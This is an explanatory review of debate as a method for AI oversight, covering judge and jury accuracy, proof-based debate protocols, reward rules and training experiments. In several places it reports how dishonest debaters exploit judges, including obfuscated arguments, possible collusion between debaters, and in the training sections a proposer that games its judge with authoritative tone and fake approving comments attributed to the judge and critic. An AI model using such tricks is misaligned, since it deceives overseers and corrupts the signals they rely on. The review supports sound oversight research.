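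When the prompt included no belief, GPT-5.2 was the only judge that clearly benefited from debate. Three small open models all lost accuracy, though only Gemma-3-4B's fall, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was clearly too large to be explained by chance. Much of the loss came from position bias towards the first argument.

### Styles that sway people

Human judges are influenced by more than their beliefs. Liu and colleagues gave detective debates to 369 people and found an average shift of 8.6 percentage points across four biasing styles. The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, and the experimenters found no evidence that the styles differed in strength. All four may have had a modest effect that was too small to detect with so few judges per style, but one or two could also have produced most of the average shift.

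The experimenters had tested each debate on six AI models and rewritten it until at least one model moved towards the biased side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure how well people resist rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI model.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. The 88 people who correctly named the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants answered the question after voting, and someone who has just rejected a side has a reason to call it biased, so this gap is weak evidence that teaching judges to recognise these styles would protect them. Only about 30% of participants identified the biased side, and 11% identified the style.

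Many participants also explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In one story, a mother says her missing son left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the lunch is in his school locker. A judge who focuses on the lunch has a good chance of solving the case, while one who thinks about motives could suspect several people.

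The experiment can't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate, because careful readers may notice such clues anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate each side's evidence, logic and replies before choosing a winner, as some competitive debate judges do. They didn't test this checklist, but it would be easy to try. The designer would need to compare judges' accuracy with and without it, not just ask them whether they found it useful.

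### Why shared errors survive a vote

Suppose three judges each pick the false answer on 20 of 100 questions. If all three are wrong on the same 20, a majority vote is too, and the extra judges add nothing. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10 questions (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%). If no two judges are wrong on the same question, the majority is always right.

*SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for cases in between. If a panel has K judges, each wrong with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

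(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

Averaging three judges' verdicts cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's if the correlation between judges, ρ, is 0, but doesn't reduce it at all if ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones and seven to 1.75, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two.

The strongest AI judges shared most of their mistakes. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-judge panels from its five best models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and needed three times as many model runs. When the models discussed their verdicts before deciding, no group did better than its strongest member did alone.

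Voting also exaggerates any tendency the judges share. If three independent judges each have a 60% chance of siding with the truth, the majority has a 65% chance, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority has only a 35% chance. Where lying is the better strategy, adding more judges of the same kind therefore can't make honesty the better one, and it makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Rhetoric that works on most people would become more effective for the same reason. If a biasing style raises a side's chance of persuading one judge from 50% to 58.6%, its chance of winning a majority vote is 63% with three such judges and 68% with seven, even if they vote independently.

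Adding judges who don't share the first judge's weakness can reverse the incentive. If one judge sides with the truth only 30% of the time on some question, and two others do so 90% of the time, the majority will be right 86% of the time.

### Voting and discussion

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares voting with discussion. For the voting, the researchers sorted 216 existing judgments into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate but never met. They counted the votes in each group equally (majority voting) and again with more confident people's votes counting for more (weighted voting).

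| Method | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains were significant, and weighted voting was the most accurate protocol for human judges. It beat majority voting by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence for weighting votes.

Part of the 19-point gain comes from majority voting, since the individual judges in these groups gained only 13 points from the debate. If judges go from being right 45% of the time to 58%, and vote independently in threes, the majority goes from being right 43% of the time to 62%. Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so it lowered the starting score and raised the final one. The debate still had to bring individual judges above 50% before a vote could help.

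Discussion after the debate did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four participants talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another version, each person talked with two AI models assigned opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase could be due to chance.

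For AI judges, the researchers first built panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the true belief to two copies in half of the panels and to only one in the other half.

| Method for three copies | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.8% | no discussion |
| Weighted vote | 55.3% | no discussion |
| Discussion, then separate verdicts | 50.5% | 50.0% |
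| Discussion until the panel agreed | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Neither kind of voting significantly improved on the answers judges gave before the debate. Requiring agreement was the only rule that significantly lowered accuracy, and most of the loss came from panels where the majority had the true belief. The researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for as many as four of the five points lost.

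During discussion, judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. When the copies could keep separate verdicts, minority judges did so 25% of the time and majority judges 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

In panels with separate verdicts, minority judges who held the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those who held the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. The difference was not significant after correction and comes only from copies of one AI model, so it is weak evidence that false arguments are more persuasive, which would be a serious problem for debate. When people discussed a debate, about as many moved to the right answer as to the wrong one.

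Mixing the judges seems to have helped. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, while accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven Claude copies. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic profiles in their prompts, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any method.

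### Can a jury stop judge hacking?

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their case is theoretical and leaves several questions open. They ask how far to trust jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury needs to be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI models. They also predict that if most jurors share a bias, a majority vote will preserve it, however large the jury.

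The Claude panels fit that prediction. When two of the three copies had the false belief, the majority was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. However, the researchers had put that belief in the prompts, so a vote was unlikely to remove it. The small-model juries are better evidence, since nobody planted the mistakes those judges shared.

The case for diverse panels is promising but incomplete. Mixed panels improved during discussion, but the researchers never had a mixed panel vote without discussion. Going by the arithmetic of voting, that arrangement should work best, because the judges would have different weaknesses and could not talk one another out of a right answer.

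Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better than majority voting for both human and AI judges, but the AI judges' confidence followed the belief given in the prompt more closely than the truth. Judges with a false belief were less confident when they answered correctly. Weighting by confidence could give a jury's most biased members the most influence. A designer should check that confident judges are more accurate before weighting votes this way.

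None of these experiments tested a jury against debaters trained to exploit it. The debaters defended whichever statement they were assigned, while Voudouris and his co-authors are concerned with the worst claims a debater could get past the jury. In the example with three judges and independent failures, a debater could still profit from lying on about 10 questions out of 100, compared with 20 for a single judge. Training would reward a debater each time it found one of those 10.

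Drawing jurors at random from a large pool for each debate might make such questions harder to exploit, because a lie would have to fool most of the pool to be worth telling. This would help little if the pool consisted of models that make the same mistakes.

A designer can measure how much judges' errors overlap before paying for a jury by testing the judges on questions with known answers. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of the questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 15%, the second judge mostly repeats the first one's mistakes, and the money would be better spent on a slightly less accurate judge that makes different mistakes.

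## Ruling on one part of an argument instead of the whole

Besides adding judges, a designer can give each judge less to decide. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to one point, such as whether the passport office still runs its two-week service, and the judge then awards the debate to whoever wins that point instead of weighing the whole transcript.

Narrowing a debate to one part of the argument lets a judge supervise arguments much longer than anyone could read, but it makes the verdict depend on the debaters reaching the right point. It also needs strict rules. Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. If the debater for Alaska responds to the point about expedited passports by proposing Hawaii, that debater has given up on Alaska. Changing your mind in conversation is often sensible, but a trained debater should have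 opened with its best answer.

### What ideal debate could decide

Irving and colleagues illustrate narrowing with a debate over how many primes there are below 1,024. Alice says 173, but the right answer is 172. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all, so Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half. If Alice's two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. Doubling the range adds only one more split.

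In the general result from 2018, ideal debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. A judge works in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long the computation takes. One such problem is whether the first player wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly. Without debate, a polynomial-time judge who checks one system's answer can handle only NP, the problems whose correct answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

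"Ideal" means that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, so he must be able to count the primes himself. No real system could do this for numbers of up to 60 digits by checking them one at a time. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows only that a winning honest strategy exists, not that a model will learn it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight.

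Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the number of bits that the judge has to read a problem's debate query complexity. They proved that PSPACE problems are essentially the ones where it grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so that doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. (Strictly, their class also lets the judge have a fixed set of notes for each length of question.)

The proof applies a rule for checking one disputed step of a calculation to the steps the judge takes to reach a verdict. Alice writes out these steps after an ordinary debate. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save very little.

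This result also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds when that power is limited, or when the judge is a language model whose reasoning nobody can write out as a list of simple steps. They also don't know whether debates between real models would need so little reading.

### Physics puzzles and evasive debaters

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

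Free-form debates fell short of this, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of their argument. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered.

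The team then wrote rules that forced the debaters to narrow their disagreement:

1. Both debaters write a short argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge rules on the last round. The winner of that round wins the whole debate.

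To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Narrowing the debate to one part of an argument made ambiguity a bigger problem. Each round allowed 250 characters for an argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. A dishonest debater could make a vague claim early on and later say it had meant whatever suited the current dispute.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved as it was at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debaters went on to examine, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. A dishonest debater must either settle the details in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

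Copying is easy with AI debaters, because the designer can run the same model again without the later messages. With people, the researchers had to approximate copying, for example by using teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems ideal debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long.

A dishonest debater could make only true claims that together suggested something false, so the team added a rule letting debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also stall by returning repeatedly to the same question, so a debater who chose where the debate went next lost a small part of their score.

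### Flaws that neither debater can find

The new rules left one problem that Barnes and Christiano (2020) could not fix in *Debate update*: obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

A simple example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. The honest debater can show this with a quick test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for numbers this large. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the range again.

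The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument by saying that the proof behind the quick test must have a mistake somewhere. Each side then claims that the other's argument has a flaw but cannot say where.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the judge could learn that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They were more worried by the physics debates, where dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every question the team had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process with others. After ten claims, about five will be false, and the debater won't know which. Those five substantial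 false claims make it easy to defend a wrong answer.

Honest arguments looked much the same. The team partly wrote out two of them, and each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. When the debaters disagreed about a basic claim, the largest gap was between near certainty and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

The difficulty is partly that experts often know things for reasons they cannot easily explain. A physicist may see the answer at once from experience, while an argument that a layperson can check might need hundreds of steps that are nothing like how the physicist thinks. The physicist's expertise may be little help in finding a mistake in them.

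Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to overturn it. Later protocols that come with proofs have each taken one of these routes. Below, Alice defends an answer and Bob challenges it.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob either accepts the argument or names one step, which the judge then checks. Because Alice writes out every step, she can't hide a mistake in an unwritten one. Bob can look for mistakes one step at a time, so he needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem.

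People disagree about many steps in a real argument, so in one version Alice predicts how people will judge a step. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She predicts that 75% of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If Bob challenges this step, the judge asks a group of human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins if it isn't.

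The proof requires that small changes in the raters' opinions have a limited effect on the conclusion. If no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result must change by no more than K points. Under this condition, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The majority result of 101 independent runs would be right about 98% of the time.

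The number of human judgements depends on K, not on the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. When K is 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers from raters to settle one step. The proof is meant to show that the number doesn't grow with the argument's length, and a practical version would need far fewer answers.

A more basic limitation is that everything has to be written out. For example, a programmer would have to document every part of a large program thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form that an AI can check but far too long to write out in a form that a person can check. The debaters can then expand only part of it, which brings back the problem of flaws that nobody can find.

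### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* takes the second route, and no longer requires Bob to locate the mistake. Alice first answers the question, and Bob says how likely the answer "yes" is to be right. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim under discussion into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true.
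3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, human judgement decides.

Alice gains when Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she named, or when they contradict his estimates from the round before.

Suppose Alice says that a number is prime because it has no factor in any of 100 ranges, and exactly one of these claims is false. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to name the false claim. Now he can say that each claim has a 1% chance of being the false one. To gain much, Alice would have to pick out a claim where 1% is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

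An honest Alice who knows all the answers can follow Bob's largest error from round to round until he contradicts either himself or the human judgement. However, a dishonest Bob could spread a little unjustified doubt over many sub-claims, so that no single estimate is far off but the whole argument looks false. To prevent this, the proof requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ times ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Alice will therefore lose if she can support a true claim only with unstable arguments.

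The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first, and it applies on average over many questions. If ρ is 4 and the debate is three levels deep, the theorem can guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But Alice must know the answers to all her sub-claims, and her arguments must be stable, with each condition failing on at most about one question in 25,600. Training must also bring the debaters very close to the equilibrium.

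Bob's task also takes a lot of computation. The proof allows him computing power that grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that factor alone is more than a billion. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the version dated July 2026.

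### A majority of 99 papers

Li, Xun and Chen then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, published in October 2026. In it, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too fragile, meaning that errors in too few of the sub-claims would overturn it. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and Alice has to defend it in the same way. At the end, the judge checks a single claim.

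Suppose that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she is wrong about if he chooses from the 66 at random.

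He then asks Alice to defend that paper, and her defence may rest on another 99 sub-claims, each resting on 99 more. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the flaw at each of the three levels, a single run catches Alice with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. Bob can repeat the process because a true claim with correct answers at every level is never caught. If the claim is false, he has a 95% chance of catching it within about 190 runs. The judge rules on one end point in each run, so this takes about 190 rulings, compared with 970,299 to check every end point.

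If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would remove her majority. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking the paper she got wrong, so he objects that her argument is too fragile, and he wins.

The designer has to decide in advance how fragile an argument can be. The table shows the downside of allowing more fragile arguments, assuming all three levels look alike.

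| Papers said to support the claim | Bob's chance of picking a false one, if the claim is false | Runs for a 95% chance of catching Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | about 1 in 4 | about 190 |
| 60 | about 1 in 5.5 | about 485 |
| 55 | about 1 in 9 | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | about 374,000 |

Bob can use the same method when some sub-claims matter more than others. He picks each one with a probability that maximizes his guaranteed chance of finding a false one, wherever Alice has put her lies. Li and colleagues call the number that determines this minimum chance fractional block sensitivity. If it is 4, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 4.

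For a given limit on fragility, this protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but honesty is a dominant strategy on every question. Bob has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know which parts are false.

Honest arguments can also lose because they are fragile. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, Alice must find another way to argue for it. Long chains of reasoning do especially badly. When all 99 steps of a proof have to be right, one hidden mistake ruins it, and picking a step at random finds that mistake only one time in 99. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols could have software check mathematical sub-claims and use debate to settle the less exact ones. Much of the reasoning people would want to supervise is neither formal mathematics nor a pile of overlapping evidence, and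 these protocols may reject it even when it is sound.

### Why a cleverer protocol may not help

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliably finding a mistake takes at least on the order of ρ^d queries about individual end points.

The proof uses two worlds in which Alice's overall question has different right answers, though the truth about most end points is the same. A checker can tell the worlds apart only by asking about an end point where they differ. Li and colleagues show that such worlds can always be arranged so that m queries give the checker an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 58 queries to be right 95% of the time in both worlds. The 190 runs in the example are about three times this minimum.

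This limit counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. If Bob had enough computing power to examine all 970,299 end points, he could find a false one and bring it to the judge, who would need to rule only once. The limit also assumes that every end point is a different question, and that the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. Li and colleagues say that going further will require relaxing this last assumption, but they doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

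Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second debater is necessary. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that nobody can be sure of having such a pair. In one of their protocols, a single system proves to a judge that it has done a long computation correctly, and the judge checks a small random sample of the human answers used in the computation. This works if changing a small share of those answers would never change the result, because a liar then has to falsify many answers and the sample is likely to include a false one.

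Chen and colleagues think this is a natural condition when people supply the answers, since a result that depends on every answer being right isn't worth much anyway. Designers could make a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But according to Li and colleagues, the protocol needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can work out her argument as she goes.

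### When the judge gets the last step wrong

All of these protocols treat human judgement as the standard of truth at the points where the argument ends and the judge rules. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows judges' rulings to vary at random, but lists how to handle judges who are wrong about particular questions as an open problem.

Even rare mistakes matter when one ruling decides a run. Suppose the judge in the example is wrong about 1% of end points, at random. If Alice has to win all 190 runs to beat Bob, she will succeed only about 15% of the time, even if she is completely honest. The designer could let her lose a few runs, but would then need around 800 runs in total to tell true claims from false ones with about 95% reliability.

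More runs don't help if the mistakes are predictable, because a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards them.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* says such proofs assume that people's answers would lead to a safe result if someone carried out the whole computation. The computation therefore has to withstand both random and systematic errors before a debate shortens it.

The person may also carry out a check incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that earlier proofs use an algorithm to do the checking and consult people only for a few judgements. Its own guarantees use separate error rates for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A designer would have to establish limits on both rates for each kind of task.

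The judge also has to trust the rule that combines the sub-claims. If all 66 papers used the same faulty dataset, each might still pass a check of its own methods. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes this problem of correlated evidence. A judge who read the whole argument might notice the shared data, but a judge who sees only one end point will not, unless the rules also let Bob challenge the decision to count papers.

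## Turning verdicts into rewards when debaters are trained

Training a debater requires converting the judge's verdict into a numerical reward, whether the verdict covers a whole argument or one disputed step. The simplest scheme gives the winner 1 and the loser 0.

A judge that does well with untrained debaters can fail once its verdicts are used as training rewards. Untrained debaters make ordinary mistakes, and the judge catches some of them. Training discourages the mistakes the judge catches and encourages the ones it misses, so the judge sees more and more of the errors it is worst at spotting.

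Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect without an opponent. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for working, then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou trained the model to produce answers that it would accept as judge. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%, so by the end being right hardly affected the reward.

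The wrong answers also fooled judges from other developers. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

Zhou found that the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before ruling, compared with 72% when the prompt just told it to work out the problem first. But this judge could solve roughly 93% of these problems when it had room to reason. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't approve a correct answer it can't find itself, so this remedy doesn't help with questions too hard for the judge, which are the ones debate is meant for.

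### How much each side gets

The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the usual rule. If the judge is 75% confident in debater A's answer, A gets a small positive reward and B gets a small negative one.

A reward rule is constant-sum if the two sides' rewards always add up to the same number, and zero-sum if that number is zero. Both kinds give the same incentives, because adding a fixed amount to everyone's reward doesn't change anyone's best move. One side can gain only at the other's expense, so the debaters have no reason to mislead the judge together. In a post about their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues warn that this safeguard works only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. AIs that are already somewhat misaligned could collude instead.

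The designer also has to decide how much to reward a debater for making the judge more confident. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used the judge's log-odds as the reward. A debater gets about 1.1 if the judge is 75% confident in their side and about 4.6 if the judge is 99% confident, and the opponent loses the same amount. Arnesen and colleagues tried a version of this but found that debaters won slightly more often when trained on the judge's confidence itself, which would be 0.75 or 0.99 in these examples.

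Some rules allow draws. The research plan that Radhakrishnan was working towards lets a debate go undecided if neither side makes a complete case, so that an obfuscated argument can't force a verdict. However, draws can reward a debater for confusing the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a draw 0.5 to each side. A liar who would win 20% of debates can expect 0.2, but gets 0.5 by confusing the judge enough to cause a draw. If a draw is worth nothing to either side, the liar no longer gains from confusion, but the rewards stop being constant-sum. Both debaters then benefit from avoiding draws, for example if one of them puts up only token resistance.

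A designer can also subtract penalties from the reward. For a critic with a word limit, the reward might be 1 − r − kw, where r is the proposer's reward, w is the number of words over the limit, and k is the penalty for each extra word. Software can count the words, so the judge's mistakes don't affect this penalty.

Penalising false criticism is harder because someone has to know which criticism is false. *ProCrit* (2026) uses an answer key. Its critic scores another model's answer about whether an image and its text are sarcastic. If the critic gives the score s, from 0 to 1, its reward is 1 − s when the answer is wrong and s − 1 when the answer is right. A critic who thinks the answer has probability q of being wrong can therefore expect

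q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(s − 1) = (2q − 1)(1 − s).

The critic benefits from a low score only if q is above one half, whereas under a constant-sum rule it gains from a rejection even if it is certain that the answer is right. But this kind of penalty depends on an answer key, which a designer could use to train the proposer directly. Debate is most needed where answer keys are hardest to get, so the penalty is often unavailable there.

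### Early training on hidden stories

The first training experiments used QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for both answers, without seeing the opposing argument, and trained the judge alongside them. After 50 steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. More skilled debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

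Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. At each turn, their eight-billion-parameter model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and rewarded that speech according to the judge's average confidence at the end. Training raised the model's win rate against its other versions from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more persuasive, but their judge became no more accurate.

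The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, so part of the 4-point gain may come from giving the judge more to read. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skill also carried over better to a judge they had not trained with, which suggests the consultants had learned what worked on one judge.

Models may not learn to follow a protocol's incentives, even if those incentives are good in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator protocol. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, the side that gives the odds, or settled into uninformative play. However, the models had one billion parameters and may have been too small to play the game at all.

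### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model, with no hidden text. The model, in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both proposer and critic on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that rate but soon surpassed it.

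In the basic debate format, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic replied, and the judge voted eight times on the final answer. The proposer's reward was r, the share of votes for the proposer, and the critic's was 1 − r. A longer format added a rebuttal by the proposer, which earned the same r. Both sides could reason privately before writing.

For each problem, the training system picked one turn at random and generated several versions of it, keeping the earlier turns fixed. It then continued the debate from each version to a verdict and updated the model on that turn only. In the basic format, about half of the training was therefore on the critic's turns.

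The table shows the proposer's highest accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding a critic produced a 2-point gain, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on true answers. The gain is probably real but less certain than the published statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that the critic version was better, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and only one run used true answers.

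### Why stable judgment matters more than two points

Finding these peaks required checking the models against an answer key throughout training. A developer without a key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they have to use the model from the end of training. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The critic's practical benefit can therefore be much larger than 2 points, depending on how long the developer would have kept training without one.

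Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. If the judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.53. If training leads the judge to accept 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, but the MCC falls to 0.20. A developer who could see only the reward would think training was going well.

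In the actual runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed level for much longer with one. Without a critic, the proposer learned to sound authoritative, rely on shortcuts, declare problems flawed, and write remarks as if they came from the judge and critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding to it. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always arrived after lunch and that the secretary typed it first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could already have typed it. The proposer's solution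 included made-up comments from the critic and judge approving of the reasoning. The real judge repeated the faulty count and accepted it.

These tricks spread easily because one trick can work on many questions, while a mathematical method may help with only a few. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the proposer's reward on those problems and its hacking of the judge both rose faster. Training on a small set of questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the proposer to fool it on many others.

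The researchers also checked whether the proposer and critic were cycling, each adapting to the other without improving, by having versions from different stages of a run play each other. Both roles improved early on and later stabilized, with no clear sign of cycling.

### A critic limited to 150 words

The critic helped only when the researchers limited how much it could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In their post, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed, probably because correct solutions no longer received much more reward than wrong ones.

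Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer must write a solution that survives any attack. Some advantage is useful because it forces the proposer to make a very strong case, but it must be small enough that correct solutions keep winning. They accept that the critic may argue falsely, as a lawyer argues a client's side whatever the facts, because the developer will use only the proposer's first answer after training.

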